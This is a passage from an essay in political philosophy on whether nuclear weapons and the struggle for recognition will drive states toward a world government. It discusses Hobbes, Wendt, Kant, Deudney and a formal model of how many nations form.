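Gauthier gave another explanation of why states can tolerate a condition that individuals cannot. In *The Logic of Leviathan*, quoted in Naishtat's *Continuity of Political Philosophy*, he says that relations between states lack "the fundamental equality" of Hobbes's state of nature, where the weakest can kill the strongest. A weak state could not destroy a strong one, though the strong one could destroy it. Naishtat adds that this was true of international relations in Hobbes's time, before nuclear deterrence.

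If anarchy was bearable for states because they were unequal, a weapon that made them equal could make it unbearable. After 1945, several realists, who hold that states without a common authority must put their own security first, reached a similar conclusion. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, call them "nuclear one-worlders". These realists thought that even a small state with nuclear weapons could "kill" a large one, so every state had more to gain than before by submitting to a common power. In 1947 the American political writer James Burnham argued that the new weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire with an absolute monopoly on them, though such an empire could be established without a contract.

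The philosopher Gregory Kavka named this reasoning the Nuclear World Government Argument in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987). He attributed it to recent writers who had applied Hobbes's case for government to a nuclear-armed world. As Kavka presents Hobbes's case, people need a sovereign to protect them from one another and to let them prosper by cooperating. The nuclear version must rely mainly on the need for protection, since states already trade on a huge scale without a world government.

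Nuclear weapons have made nearly every state easier to destroy, but they have not given every state the ability to destroy the others. Bull considers "a unit veto system", in which every state could instantly destroy every other, and says that it had not come about by 1981 and might never do so. Only nine of the roughly 200 states have nuclear weapons today.

### How far states resemble persons

The contract argument needs states to resemble people only in the ways that give each party a reason to submit. Hannah Arendt supposed that Hobbes's commonwealths, like his individuals, must keep expanding their power just to preserve themselves. In *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, Jaede (2015) reports wide agreement that this reading is inaccurate, and traces some of the differences between persons and states to Hobbes's view that commonwealths are artefacts.

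States are few and deal with one another for decades, unlike Hobbes's multitude of individuals, so they can punish cheating themselves. Suppose the states in the first table choose again each year, with a probability *d* that another year follows, and each disarms for as long as the other always has. A state that keeps the agreement can expect a total of 3/(1 − *d*). If it cheats, it gets 4 that year and 1 in each later year, for an expected total of 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when *d* is one third or more. Two states could therefore observe a disarmament treaty with no authority above them, which counts against the premise that only enforcement makes promises reliable. A supporter of the contract argument can reply that this works only if the victim notices the breach in time and survives to respond. A state that secretly kept a nuclear arsenal might win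 decisively before the other could do so.

States are also much less equal than people. Bull points out that great powers have been safer than small ones, and that islands have at times been safer than countries on a continent. Canada between the wars was compared to a "fireproof house", while Belgium and Holland were in the front line. A strong enough state may prefer anarchy to any common law. If State A got 3.5 instead of 1 when both states armed, it would have no reason to sign. The contractarian can answer that Hobbes never claimed people were equally strong. He said that weak people could combine against a strong one, and weak states can do that too. If a great power still won't join, the others can offer it better terms, such as a veto, but that would depart from Hobbes's rule that each party should keep only as much liberty as it would allow the rest.

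A state is harder to destroy than a person is to kill, at least by ordinary means. Bull cites Spinoza's observation that individuals sleep, fall ill and grow old, while a commonwealth can organise a defence that does not depend on any one member. He also cites Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who held that war never consists of a single blow and that even a defeated state may recover. The contractarian replies that a nuclear war could be a single blow, and could kill a whole people along with destroying its state. This seems right about a large nuclear war, but it does not apply to most of the wars states fight.

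Naishtat points out that states would lose something by entering the contract that individuals would not. A person who submits to a sovereign is still a person with a private conscience, but a state that gives up its liberty ceases to be a state. A state that cared only about its own survival would therefore have to refuse. The contractarian can reply that a contract should protect people, who do not die when their state joins a larger one. I think this answers the moral objection but not the practical one, because governments would have to sign the contract and might care a good deal about the state's survival.

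Unlike a person who makes a contract for herself, a government that signs for a state commits millions of people, many of whom may object. Individuals could avoid this problem by making the contract directly. Bull says that none of the contract theorists from Plato to Rawls considered a world government formed this way. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Anacharsis Cloots, an eighteenth-century radical who used contract theory to argue for replacing all states with one republic of humanity.

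A contractarian could also point out that, for Hobbes, once the majority has chosen a sovereign, those who voted against it count as having authorised it too. As Bull explains, Hobbes's subjects owe no obedience to a sovereign that has failed to protect them. If no government can reliably stop a large missile attack, a strict Hobbesian might conclude that citizens are already free to seek a better protector. However, this reasoning would justify submitting to almost any power that could offer protection, including a tyrant.

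### Security without a sovereign

Deterrence gives states a protection that Hobbes's individuals lack. A person killed in her sleep cannot hit back, but a state whose cities have been destroyed may still be able to launch missiles from submarines. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* reports that the realist Kenneth Waltz regarded nuclear deterrence as essentially the perfect form of defence and thought that a world full of nuclear-armed states would never see war. An essay published by E-IR quotes him in 2009 calling nuclear weapons "the best peace-keeping weapons the world has ever known".

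If Waltz was right, the payoff of 1 for arming was much too low. Two states that can destroy each other, and therefore never fight, might get 2.9 each. They would still do slightly better by disarming, but the gain would hardly justify the risks of creating a world government. Bull noticed that nuclear weapons had worked against the contract. The fear of death was supposed to drive people out of the state of nature, but it had helped keep the nuclear powers there, armed against each other.

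Contractarians reply that deterrence has to work every time. The E-IR essay contrasts Waltz with the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that the organisations running new nuclear arsenals were likely to behave in ways that lead to deliberate or accidental war. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* adds that a warning system could fail, a leader could panic or a third party could provoke an attack. It also points out that the superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba, an issue that did not affect the basic security of either. Even a small annual risk becomes large over time. If the chance were 1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century would be about 63 per cent.

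Nobody knows the true annual figure, and the calculation assumes that it stays constant. It also leaves out the risk that a world government could break down or fall into civil war. The contract would make people safer only if that risk, combined with the risk of the transition to world government, were lower than the risk of leaving things as they are.

### Having a reason to unite and being able to

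Even if all these replies succeed, they show only that states have a reason to unite. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, the realists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded around 1960 that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but they knew of no way to create one, because neither superpower would ever consent.

Bull describes the underlying problem as a classic difficulty for Hobbes. If covenants without the sword are only words, it is hard to see how people could make the covenant that creates the sword. The problem is worse for states, because a common power could not control the great powers until they disarmed, and they would not disarm until it could control them. Craig reports that in 1946, during the discussions that led to the Baruch Plan, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff considered even a "99% guarantee" against cheating inadequate.

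The game shows why this need not have been paranoia. Suppose a state that disarms while its rival secretly builds a bomb loses 1,000 points instead of getting 0. If the chance that the rival complies is 99 per cent, disarming is worth 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −7, whereas each state gets 1 if there is no agreement and both are armed. The state does better by disarming only if the chance of compliance is above 99.8 per cent, even though both states would still prefer mutual disarmament to an arms race.

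Conquest would avoid the need for trust. Bull observes that Hobbes's theory gives people no good reason to resist a world government established by force, since they may submit to any conqueror willing to protect them. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* recounts that the philosopher Bertrand Russell went further and once argued for war on the Soviet Union as the only way to get a global government. The same essay answers the charge that world government is impractical by noting that states grew out of warring groups with different cultures and ideologies. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks such groups can never unite, but many of them were united by conquest, and a war of conquest between nuclear powers could be the catastrophe that the contract is supposed to prevent.

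The remaining possibility is that states change until an agreement becomes possible. Kant expected the spread of republican government to bring about this change, and Wendt expects the struggle for recognition to do so.

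## The prediction that a world state will form

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt predicts that states will unite whether or not anyone intends it. His argument is teleological, meaning that it explains a process partly by the outcome the process is heading towards. He models it on the growth of an animal. A puppy does not try to become a dog, and accidents affect how it grows, but it will become one unless it dies first.

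In Wendt's account, instability drives the process, and the end state does not cause the earlier steps backwards in time. States under anarchy can settle into several arrangements, but he argues that each leaves someone with a reason to upset it, until a world state removes the last such reason. He allows that the process may reverse for a time, and that an asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse could end it.

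Wendt's published article guesses that a world state will form in "100–200(?) years", while a draft from January 2003 said within 100. He insists that nothing in the argument depends on the guess, so the theory could survive if the guess is wrong, but there is also no date by which the absence of a world state would refute it.

### Weapons and recognition

One of the two forces driving the process is the growing destructiveness of war. States that cannot trust each other arm themselves, and one way to get ahead is to invent a better weapon. If the weapon works, rivals copy it, and every state then needs more arms than before to be safe. Wendt takes from Deudney the idea that weapons determine how large a state must be to protect its people. Gunpowder and artillery helped kings defeat feudal lords and build larger territorial states. These states protected their people reasonably well for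 centuries, but nuclear missiles can destroy one in a single attack. Deudney treats new weapons as shocks from outside the system of states and so claims only that integration is probable, whereas Wendt thinks that anarchy itself keeps producing them.

Even so, Wendt does not think that dangerous weapons are enough to produce a world state. Like critics of the contract argument, he points to deterrence and to the difficulty of creating a common power. The argument from weapons also assumes that states want the same things throughout the process. Wendt thinks that their sense of who "we" are has to widen, and he takes his explanation of how this happens from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel.

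This second force is the struggle for recognition. If you recognise someone, you accept limits on how you may treat them, and you owe them reasons if you overstep those limits. A slave has no such protection, and neither does an enemy in Hobbes's state of nature. Wendt's argument concerns only legal standing as an independent person whose rights everyone must respect. He leaves out esteem, such as admiration for intelligence or virtue, because no state can guarantee it.

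People want this standing partly for safety and partly because their identity depends on others. Nobody can be a teacher without students who treat her as one, and Wendt thinks that nobody can be a self without recognition from others either. He ranks the desire for recognition equally with the desire for security, since people risk their lives for recognition in wars and revolutions. Groups want recognition too. A soldier may kill a foreigner simply because she belongs to another country, so even a citizen with full rights at home lacks secure standing in the world as long as other states are free to attack hers.

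### Why unequal recognition is supposed to fail

Wanting recognition does not give anyone a reason to grant it to others, and Wendt admits that many would prefer to receive it without returning it. He gives two reasons why this cannot last. The first is that people who are denied recognition obey half-heartedly, and when they resist, rulers must spend heavily on coercion. The second comes from Hegel's story of a master and a slave. The master forces the slave to acknowledge him, but the acknowledgement is worth nothing to him because he thinks the slave is worthless. To get recognition worth having, he must first grant the slave equal standing.

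Hegel's story has a gap, because the master can seek recognition from other masters. Slaveholders in the American South had each other's respect, and a great power can be recognized by other great powers while it ignores small ones. The story shows at most that everyone needs some equals. The argument from cost is better, but the cost of repression depends on the means available to rulers, and it could fall.

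Wendt knows that very unequal societies have survived for centuries. He attributes this to fear, the difficulty of organising a revolt and upbringings that teach people they deserve no better, and he maintains that the desire for recognition persists underneath. He may be right, but on this account even a thousand years without a slave revolt would not count against the theory, although a revolt would support it.

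### The five stages

Wendt's stages are a sequence of problems that a world state would solve, and he says that few periods of history match them exactly. The first is a *system of states* that regard each other as enemies without rights. A state much stronger than its neighbour conquers it, and repeated conquests could leave only one state. If that state grants the people it conquered full standing, the world state has arrived early. Otherwise, the conquered eventually try to break away, and anarchy returns. Two equally strong states wear each other down until each accepts the other's right to exist, which is roughly how Wendt reads the Peace of Westphalia of 1648.

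According to Jebari and Adler, the realist John Mearsheimer thinks that a state can dominate its own region but not the whole world, because "the stopping power of water" makes it too hard to conquer and control distant lands. They reply that the British Empire, which came closest to world dominance, did struggle to control distant major powers, but that a future hegemon would have nuclear-powered fleets, equipment in space, long-range drones and cyber weapons. This shows that oceans matter less than they did, but not that conquest has become easier, since a defender can use much of the same technology against an approaching fleet, and a nuclear-armed defender can threaten the invader's cities.

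Mearsheimer's claim about oceans does not rule out union by consent, which is the route Wendt expects. In his 2015 talk, Wendt doubted that anyone could conquer the world, given how limited even American power had proved. But Mearsheimer also argues that international institutions serve the powerful states that build them, and that other states will therefore not submit to them peacefully. This argument is the more serious challenge to Wendt, and Jebari and Adler leave it to liberal theorists to answer.

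In the second stage, a *society of states*, each state accepts the others' right to exist but still fights limited wars over territory or advantage. As weapons improve, these wars become more expensive. They also become harder to justify to the people who fight them, because a soldier defending his country's existence is defending his own standing in the world, but dying for a border province does nothing for that standing. Wendt expects citizens to press this point on their leaders until states stop fighting. He treats the Second World War as a temporary return to the first stage. He says an Axis victory would not have changed the eventual outcome, because the conquered peoples would have either revolted or won recognition.

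States in the third stage, *world society*, settle all their disputes peacefully but have no duty to help each other. A revolution could still bring an aggressive government to power in one of them. Wendt considers three states, A, B and C. A and B are at peace and save money by leaving their common border lightly defended. If C threatens only B, A still has a reason to help, because a victorious C would put a hostile army on that border. B has the same reason to help A. States that think as a team in this way are more likely to survive, so he expects the practice to spread.

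The system reaches the fourth stage, *collective security*, once every state treats an attack on one as an attack on all. Kant's federation stops at about this stage. Its members help each other willingly, but they remain sovereign and nobody can compel them to help.

### The last step

Wendt calls the move from collective security to the fifth stage, the *world state*, the most difficult step in his argument, because members of a collective security system already seem to have what they want. But a member could leave and rearm, and the others would have no right to stop it. Each state also keeps the right to decide that some foreigners are enemies whom it may kill. Even if it never uses this right, its recognition of foreigners depends on its goodwill. Wendt thinks that such recognition is not really recognition, and that only a common power able to enforce recognition can make it secure.

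He gives two reasons why states would go forward at this point rather than back. They would remember what war was like before collective security, as Europeans remembered the world wars when they began to integrate. States that already defended each other's citizens would also find it hard to explain, even to themselves, refusing to make that duty binding.

The argument about enforcement seems to count against a world state too. If recognition is real only when a higher power can enforce it, a world state could not provide it either, because no higher power could make the world state recognize its own members. Wendt could say that the members would restrain it from within, through courts, public debate and the national armies he lets them keep. But if internal restraints are good enough for a world state, a collective security system might have good enough restraints too.

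The great powers are a further difficulty, because they already enjoy most of the benefits of recognition without being bound to return it. In 2003 Wendt expected destructive weapons to spread until weaker parties, such as North Korea and al-Qaeda, could threaten the great powers. He also thought that smaller states might merge into new rivals. A rational great power would then prefer a world in which others had no grievance against it. However, it could also respond with deterrence, export controls or pressure on the states concerned, without giving up sovereignty.

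By 2015 Wendt conceded that nobody could force the United States to join a world state. He argued that it would join anyway, because Americans could not indefinitely reconcile their liberal principles with an unaccountable right to kill foreigners. This argument would not apply to a great power without liberal principles. Wendt now assumes that liberal democracy will have spread everywhere first, which adds a condition to his prediction.

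Wendt defines a world state as a security community with mutual defence and binding authority over force. He thinks that to last, it would also have to give every person and every people equal standing, because otherwise the struggle would resume inside it. It would have no foreigners to define itself against. Wendt suggests that its own members would recognise it, and that it could define itself against the anarchy of the past, as modern Germany defines itself partly against the Nazi state.

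### Objections about choice and desire

Wendt was one of the founders of constructivism, the school of international relations which holds that states' interests and identities depend on shared ideas and can change with them. He was known for the slogan "anarchy is what states make of it". Shannon (2005) argues in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that the prediction contradicts this idea. If people can remake the structures they live under, a world state is possible but not inevitable, and progress towards one may be reversed. Shannon also objects that calling a world state inevitable distracts from the useful question of what people would have to do to bring one about.

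Wendt's article had partly anticipated this. He wrote that there are many routes to a world state and that people choose among them. They can speed up the process if they believe in it, but he warned that the same belief could be used to excuse war against those who resist. In his exchange with Shannon (Shannon and Wendt 2005), he replied that teleological thinking helps people see how their daily actions help or hinder the outcome, gives them hope of a world state, and encourages the belief that collectives can decide their own fate.

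These benefits of believing the theory are not evidence that it is true. Shannon's objection doesn't refute it either, because people's free choices can be predictable when their circumstances give nearly everyone the same reason to act, as when a crowd leaves a burning theatre. The dispute therefore depends on whether every arrangement other than a world state gives someone a strong enough reason to change it, which is hardest to believe of collective security.

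In *Frustrated sovereigns*, Epstein, Lindemann and Sending (2018) question whether the struggle for recognition can end. Like Wendt, they start from Hegel's master and slave, but conclude that the desire for recognition cannot be satisfied. On their account, states and other actors seek recognition to gain a greater capacity to act, and this aim rests on an ideal of sovereign agency that nobody can achieve. If so, members of a world state would still feel thwarted, and Wendt's final stage would be no more stable than the others.

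Wendt can reply that he only claimed a world state would satisfy the desire for equal legal standing, which laws can provide. He expects struggles over esteem to continue peacefully inside the world state. This reply works fairly well for individuals but less well for nations. Scots and Catalans have the same legal rights as their fellow citizens, yet many of them want a state of their own. If equal standing for a nation means full sovereignty, a world state cannot offer it.

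In *Freedom, the State, and War*, Lee points to another problem with Wendt's use of Hegel. Hegel thought that people become free by living under the institutions of a particular state, and that citizens who are reconciled with their state become more attached to it. This attachment can push the state towards confrontation with others. If Hegel was right, people who succeed in the struggle for recognition at home could become more willing to fight for their country, whereas Wendt's second stage requires them to become less willing.

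### Counting independent communities

The history of political units gives some evidence about where the international system is going. Wendt cites a 1978 estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that about 600,000 independent political communities existed in 1000 BC. There are now about 200. Carneiro extrapolated the decline and concluded that a single world state might emerge around 2300.

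A simpler extrapolation gives a much later date. If the number of political units fell from 600,000 to 200 over 3,000 years, it halved about every 260 years. At that rate, 200 states would take nearly 2,000 more years to become one. Carneiro's date requires consolidation to go several times faster than its long-run average, and Wendt's outer guess of 200 years requires the number to halve about every 26 years. The starting date is also uncertain. In his 2015 talk, Wendt placed the 600,000 units 5,000 years ago, which would make the average decline even slower. Most of the early units were also tribes and other small communities, so their absorption by larger neighbours may be weak evidence about whether modern states will merge.

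The number of states has risen since 1945. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193. Some of the newcomers were older states that joined late, but most were former colonies or parts of states that broke up. Wendt thinks decolonisation supports his prediction of a world state. In 1945 most people lived in empires that denied them full standing, and he thinks nations must win recognition separately before they can unite on terms they will accept.

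This is a reasonable account of why colonies wanted independence. But if both a fall and a rise in the number of states support the theory, counting states cannot test it. A better test is whether nations that have won independence later give up control over armed force to a larger union. Tanganyika and Zanzibar did so in 1964, when they formed what is now Tanzania, but such mergers are rare.

Wendt finds it implausible that the last two states would balance each other forever, so he challenges sceptics to explain why states would ever stop consolidating. Economists offer a reason why consolidation would stop long before only two states remained.

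### A model of the number of nations

Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore set out this answer in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). A larger state shares the cost of government among more taxpayers, but more of its citizens live far from the government or want policies far from the ones it chooses. In their basic model, the world's population is spread evenly along a line of length 1, and each government is at the middle of its state's segment. Each government costs a fixed amount *k*, which the state's citizens share equally, and each person loses *ga* per unit of distance from the government.

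With *N* equal states, the average distance from government is 1/(4*N*) and the tax per person is *kN*. The average person's total cost is therefore *ga*/(4*N*) + *kN*. This is lowest when *ga*/(4*N*²) = *k*, so the efficient number of states is ½√(*ga*/*k*).

Voters would choose more than the efficient number of states if border changes required a majority in every affected state. Going from *N* to *N* + 1 states cuts the average distance by 1/(4*N*(*N* + 1)), but the median voter's distance falls by twice as much. A majority therefore favours another state as long as *ga*/(2*N*(*N* + 1)) exceeds the extra tax *k*. For large *N*, voters stop adding states at about √(*ga*/2*k*), roughly 1.4 times the efficient number.

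The smallest case shows how voters could break up a world state that was worth keeping. Let *ga* be 6 and *k* be 1:

| Average cost per person | One world state | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from government | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Tax | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.50 | 2.75 |

The formulas give 1.22 for the efficient number and 1.73 for the voting equilibrium, which round to one state and two states. The average person is better off with one. But a split would bring everyone in the outer quarter at each end of the line 0.25 closer to a government, which is worth 1.50 to them, and would raise their tax by only 1.00. Some people slightly nearer the middle would gain as well, so about 58 per cent in all would vote to divide the world state, even though those near the old capital would lose heavily.

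In this model, a majority keeps a single world state only if *ga* is less than 4 times *k*. The model produces 200 states when *ga* is about 80,000 times *k*, so going from 200 states to one would require the ratio of *ga* to *k* to fall by a factor of about 20,000. That figure is not a literal estimate, because the model treats the world as a line, but it shows that a few economies of scale would fall far short of producing a world state.

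Alesina and Spolaore also find that closer economic integration increases the number of countries, because a small country with access to world markets depends less on a large home market. Jebari and Adler instead take the growth of trade, from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022, as a sign that a world system of governance could emerge within a few centuries. Both could be right, because Jebari and Adler count a close union of separate states as such a system. In that case, growing trade would not be evidence for a world state in Wendt's sense.

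Wendt's supporters could object that the basic model leaves out war. If each additional state makes a catastrophic war more likely, its real cost is much higher than *k*, and the efficient number of states is lower. That would strengthen the case for uniting, but it would change a vote on secession only if voters took this risk into account.

### A group without rivals

In 2024 Timothy Waring, Zachary Wood and Eörs Szathmáry raised an evolutionary objection in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene and may obstruct its global solutions*. They argue that human groups grew because large, well-organised groups outcompeted their rivals, spreading the practices that helped them win. A group that included everyone would have no competitors, so this process could not favour the practices that make global cooperation work. They focus mainly on environmental problems,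 and they expect competition between groups to obstruct global solutions.

The objection is awkward for Wendt because his third stage relies on a similar process. States defend one another against a common threat, and those that act as a team outlast those that do not. Once the team includes every state, no outside threat remains. Memories of past anarchy might give people a reason to value a world state, but there would be no rival that might replace a badly run world state with a better one.

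Rivalry could still produce a world state if one of the last two powers conquered the other. People can also design institutions and copy what has worked elsewhere, without waiting for competition to select them. The Americans who drafted a federal constitution in 1787 did this, but they had European empires to worry about, and the founders of a world state would have no outside rivals.

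## The case for a federation that restrains power

Even if states are going to unite, they have to choose what kind of union to form. Wendt's answer is a world state that controls all legitimate force. Kant and Deudney also want to end lawless relations between states, but both are wary of a single power strong enough to do so alone. Kant settles for a league that states join freely and that cannot coerce them. Deudney wants a federal republic in which states control the most destructive weapons jointly, so that neither a state nor the republic can easily use them.

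### Kant's argument for leaving the lawless condition

In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant agrees with Hobbes that neighbours without a common law are in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting. Besides the danger, he objects that no court can hear a dispute between two states about their rights, so they fight, and the stronger state wins whether or not it is in the right. A peace treaty ends that war but leaves both sides free to find a pretext for another.

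Deterrence would probably not satisfy Kant, even if it never failed. Kleingeld (2006) explains in *Kant's Theory of Peace* that Kant thinks the mere possibility that others will violate someone's freedom is enough to require laws and a power to enforce them. Two nuclear states too frightened to fight would still be settling their disputes by strength.

Kant concludes that states should give up their lawless freedom and live under public, coercive laws, as individuals did when they formed states. The result would be what he calls a world republic, a growing state of nations that eventually included everyone on Earth. But he says states do not want this, so if everything is not to be lost, they must make do with a "negative surrogate", an expanding league that prevents war. He admits that war could still break out at any time.

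The league would protect its members' freedom without having any power over them. Kleingeld describes it as a congress where delegates could bring complaints and submit disputes to arbitration. Kant hoped it would grow around one powerful republic. He wanted every state to become a republic, because citizens who have to fight and pay for a war will think hard before agreeing to one. The evidence for this is mixed. Kleingeld cites Michael Doyle's study of two centuries of wars, which suggests that democracies do not start wars against each other. They do fight non-democracies, about as readily as non-democracies fight among themselves. A league of democracies might therefore be peaceful internally and still dangerous to states outside it.

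### Why he settled for a league

In a 1784 essay, Kant had wanted a federation that could enforce its decisions, and scholars disagree about why he changed his mind. According to Kleingeld, most think the league was his final recommendation, and many of them accuse him of inconsistency. Kant often criticised writers who lowered a moral standard because people were unlikely to meet it, and he seems to do the same here. Critics from Johann Gottlieb Fichte (in 1796) to Jürgen Habermas have therefore wanted to give the league military power over its members.

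Other readers think Kant had good reasons to reject a world government. Kant says that many nations in one state would be a single nation, which contradicts the idea of a law between nations. He also prefers separate states, even in a condition of war, to a "universal monarchy" in which one power has absorbed the rest. His reason is that laws lose their influence as a government's reach grows. The philosopher John Rawls said he was following Kant's lead when he defended a confederation of free peoples and opposed any world government.

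Kleingeld argues instead that the world republic remained Kant's goal and that the league was the only permissible way to reach it. Individuals in a state of nature have no legal order, so forcing them into a state does not override anything they have decided together. Citizens of an existing state do have one, and forcing them into a larger union would override their right to decide for themselves whether to join, even if the union were more just. A people may want to be rid of its despot without wanting to join a particular federation. Kleingeld compares forced membership to a government freeing a woman from an abusive husband and then marrying her to a better man without asking her.

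Kleingeld's reading fits the text best. Kant says that reason requires the world republic, and his warning about universal monarchy concerns conquest or absorption, not a union that states choose. However, he says very little about how a league would become a republic. Mikalsen (2010) reports that Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka, like Kleingeld, see the league as a stage on the way to a world state, but think Kant allowed states to coerce others by force. Kant does remark that someone who asks a neighbour for a guarantee of peace and doesn't get one may treat that neighbour as an enemy, but this doesn't imply a right to force the neighbour to become a fellow citizen.

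Friedrich Gentz, an early critic, objected that a voluntary league makes no difference, because members will leave as soon as they see an advantage in war. Kleingeld answers that Kant never claimed the league would bring lasting peace by itself, and that regular negotiation may still help. This is a good answer for border disputes but less reassuring about nuclear war, since a nuclear power would need to leave the league only once to start one.

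The argument from autonomy is also limited, because a people may have the right to choose its own constitution but much less clearly has the right to keep weapons that could kill everyone else. A union could therefore control the weapons and leave the constitutions alone, roughly as Deudney proposes.

### Deudney's third option

Kant thought that even "a nation of devils" could set up a state if it arranged its members' selfish drives so that they checked one another. Deudney's federation relies on a similar idea. In his 1995 article *The Philadelphian system*, he argues that a theory of security has to deal with despotism at home as well as attack from abroad, because people are exposed to their own state under hierarchy and to other states under anarchy. He calls his alternative to both "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain one another and no one is in command.

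Craig sums up Deudney's objection to a world state as "death by state". Governments have also killed their own people, so a world state that could kill its citizens with impunity would not have solved the security problem. Nuclear weapons make this domestic danger worse. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), a survey of those who think these weapons require a new world order, Deudney writes that building and maintaining them has made states more monarchic and secretive and less accountable. For instance, the American president can order a nuclear launch without asking Congress.

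Deudney's remedy is to demobilise the means of destruction, separate them and slow them down. He points out that most of what people call nuclear arms control has dealt with missiles, aircraft and deployment sites, and hardly at all with warheads. Ballistic missiles can reach anywhere on Earth in under an hour, so he thinks a ban on them deserves more attention. He describes modest and ambitious arms control as two ends of one scale, since both aim at "lengthening the fuse". At the ambitious end, no assembled weapons would exist, but states would still know how to build them, and the fear of rearmament would still deter war.

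The government needed for this could be small. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* describes Deudney's argument in *Bounding Power* (2007) that rulers have used foreign threats to justify heavy taxes, conscription and the suppression of dissent, and that a world government would have no foreign threats to invoke. That is true, but it would still have to look for hidden bombs and for groups trying to make them, and Deudney warns that measures against nuclear terrorism erode individual rights. A small world government is therefore plausible only if large, visible arsenals are the main danger. If a few people in a basement could do comparable harm, inspectors would have to search a great many private buildings.

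### Several keys to one weapon

According to Jebari and Adler, Deudney wants control systems that require several separate authorities to agree before anyone can use nuclear weapons. No such system exists on a world scale, but parts of it have existed. From 1959 to 1963, Britain had American Thor missiles that needed two keys. A British officer turned one to start the launch, and an American officer turned the other to arm the warhead. China long stored most of its warheads away from its missiles.

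A global version might combine these features. Each nuclear state would take the warheads off its missiles and store them at distant sites, where guards from several other countries would live alongside its own. A government would need the consent of its legislature and an international council to remove a warhead, and reassembling the weapons would take weeks. A government could still overpower the foreign guards, but the other nuclear states would know at once and could begin reassembling their own weapons before it had finished. Deterrence would survive, though retaliation would be slower, and a false alarm could no longer start a nuclear war.

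This arrangement has two weak points. Missiles on submarines are the safest part of a state's arsenal because nobody knows where they are, and bringing their warheads ashore would give up that protection. A few hidden weapons would also be worth far more than they are now once everyone else's had been taken apart. The economist Thomas Schelling warned in 1962 that a disarmed world could also produce a race to rearm, with each side starting because it fears the other is about to. A sudden war is less likely when weapons take longer to make ready, but the side that starts first still has an advantage.

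Craig makes a more political objection, that any such regime would in practice be run by the United States and its allies, and that nuclear powers that are not liberal democracies would reject it as a Pax Americana. He thinks only a world state with a monopoly of force could assure every country that all the others had disarmed for good. Joint custody partly answers this objection, because Russia or China would hold keys to American weapons too. But Craig recognises that his own solution has the same problem, because states will also reject a world government that one of them effectively dominates.

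Craig also observes that no powerful supranational arms control body appeared during or after the Cold War. Deudney replies to such critics that arms control worked but states failed to keep it up. Russia and the United States did cut their arsenals substantially, which gives his reply some support. But the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and security that lasts only while governments choose to renew it is close to what Gentz complained of. Deudney therefore needs more than treaties. On Jebari and Adler's account, he wants an institution so important that even the strongest states depend on it for their security.

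### Would it be an agent?

A group can divide power and still reach consistent decisions and carry them out, as an agent must. If a law needs the consent of two chambers and a president, the three may disagree constantly, but they still produce one set of laws, which courts can interpret as a consistent whole. Requiring unanimity or a large enough majority also protects a group from the discursive dilemma.

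The price is that good proposals fail along with bad ones. Suppose that each authority in a system approves 90 per cent of the proposals it ought to approve and, by mistake, 10 per cent of those it ought to reject:

| Invented case | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| One authority decides | 10% | 90% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 72.9% |

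Requiring two out of three is better than a single authority on both counts. Requiring all three almost eliminates bad decisions, but it also blocks more than a quarter of the good ones. If all nine nuclear-armed states had to agree, they would approve only about 39 per cent of good proposals. (The figures assume that the authorities make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same faulty warning system, extra signatures would add much less safety.)

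The strictest rule seems right for firing a nuclear weapon, because a mistaken launch is so much worse than a mistaken delay. It is a poor rule for stopping a state that is secretly building bombs, especially if that state or its ally holds one of the keys. Deudney's republic would have to do both jobs. It could perhaps act as an agent when stopping secret bomb-building, yet do little more than prevent launches when controlling existing weapons.

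One way round the problem is to change what happens when members disagree. The Security Council did this in 2015, when it lifted its sanctions on Iran under a nuclear agreement. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September, though Russia and China denied that this was valid. A default can therefore produce a decision without a consensus, but members still have to carry it out.

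### The American states before and after 1789

The thirteen American states tried two different unions within a decade. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, each state had one vote in Congress. Nine states had to agree before Congress could go to war, make a treaty or borrow money, and all thirteen had to agree to any change in the Articles. Congress could still form plans under these rules, and it finished a war and negotiated a peace, but it had no way to make the states carry out their share of its plans.

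Congress could not tax, so it asked the states for money and received only some of it. In 1781 it proposed a duty of 5 per cent on imports, but Rhode Island's refusal was enough to defeat the plan. New York defeated a later version. In the peace treaty of 1783, Congress promised that British creditors would meet no legal obstacle in recovering their debts. Several states obstructed them anyway, and Britain gave this as a reason for keeping its forts on American soil. Congress was authorised to speak for the confederation, but foreign governments learned to put less trust in its promises.

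From 1789 the new federal government could tax people directly, and its treaties were law that judges in every state had to apply. It settled the question of the debts with Britain in a treaty of 1794, and the British left the forts two years later. The United States had become a much more capable agent, but the constitution still divided power so that no one was in sole charge. The president commands the armed forces, Congress declares war and votes the money, and two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty.

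The best historical evidence for Deudney's third option is the American union between 1787 and 1861, which *The Philadelphian system* treats as a working negarchy. The union was not a state in Weber's sense, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, but its members had too little autonomy for it to count as a system of states. The states kept their own militias, and for more than seventy years they did not go to war with one another.

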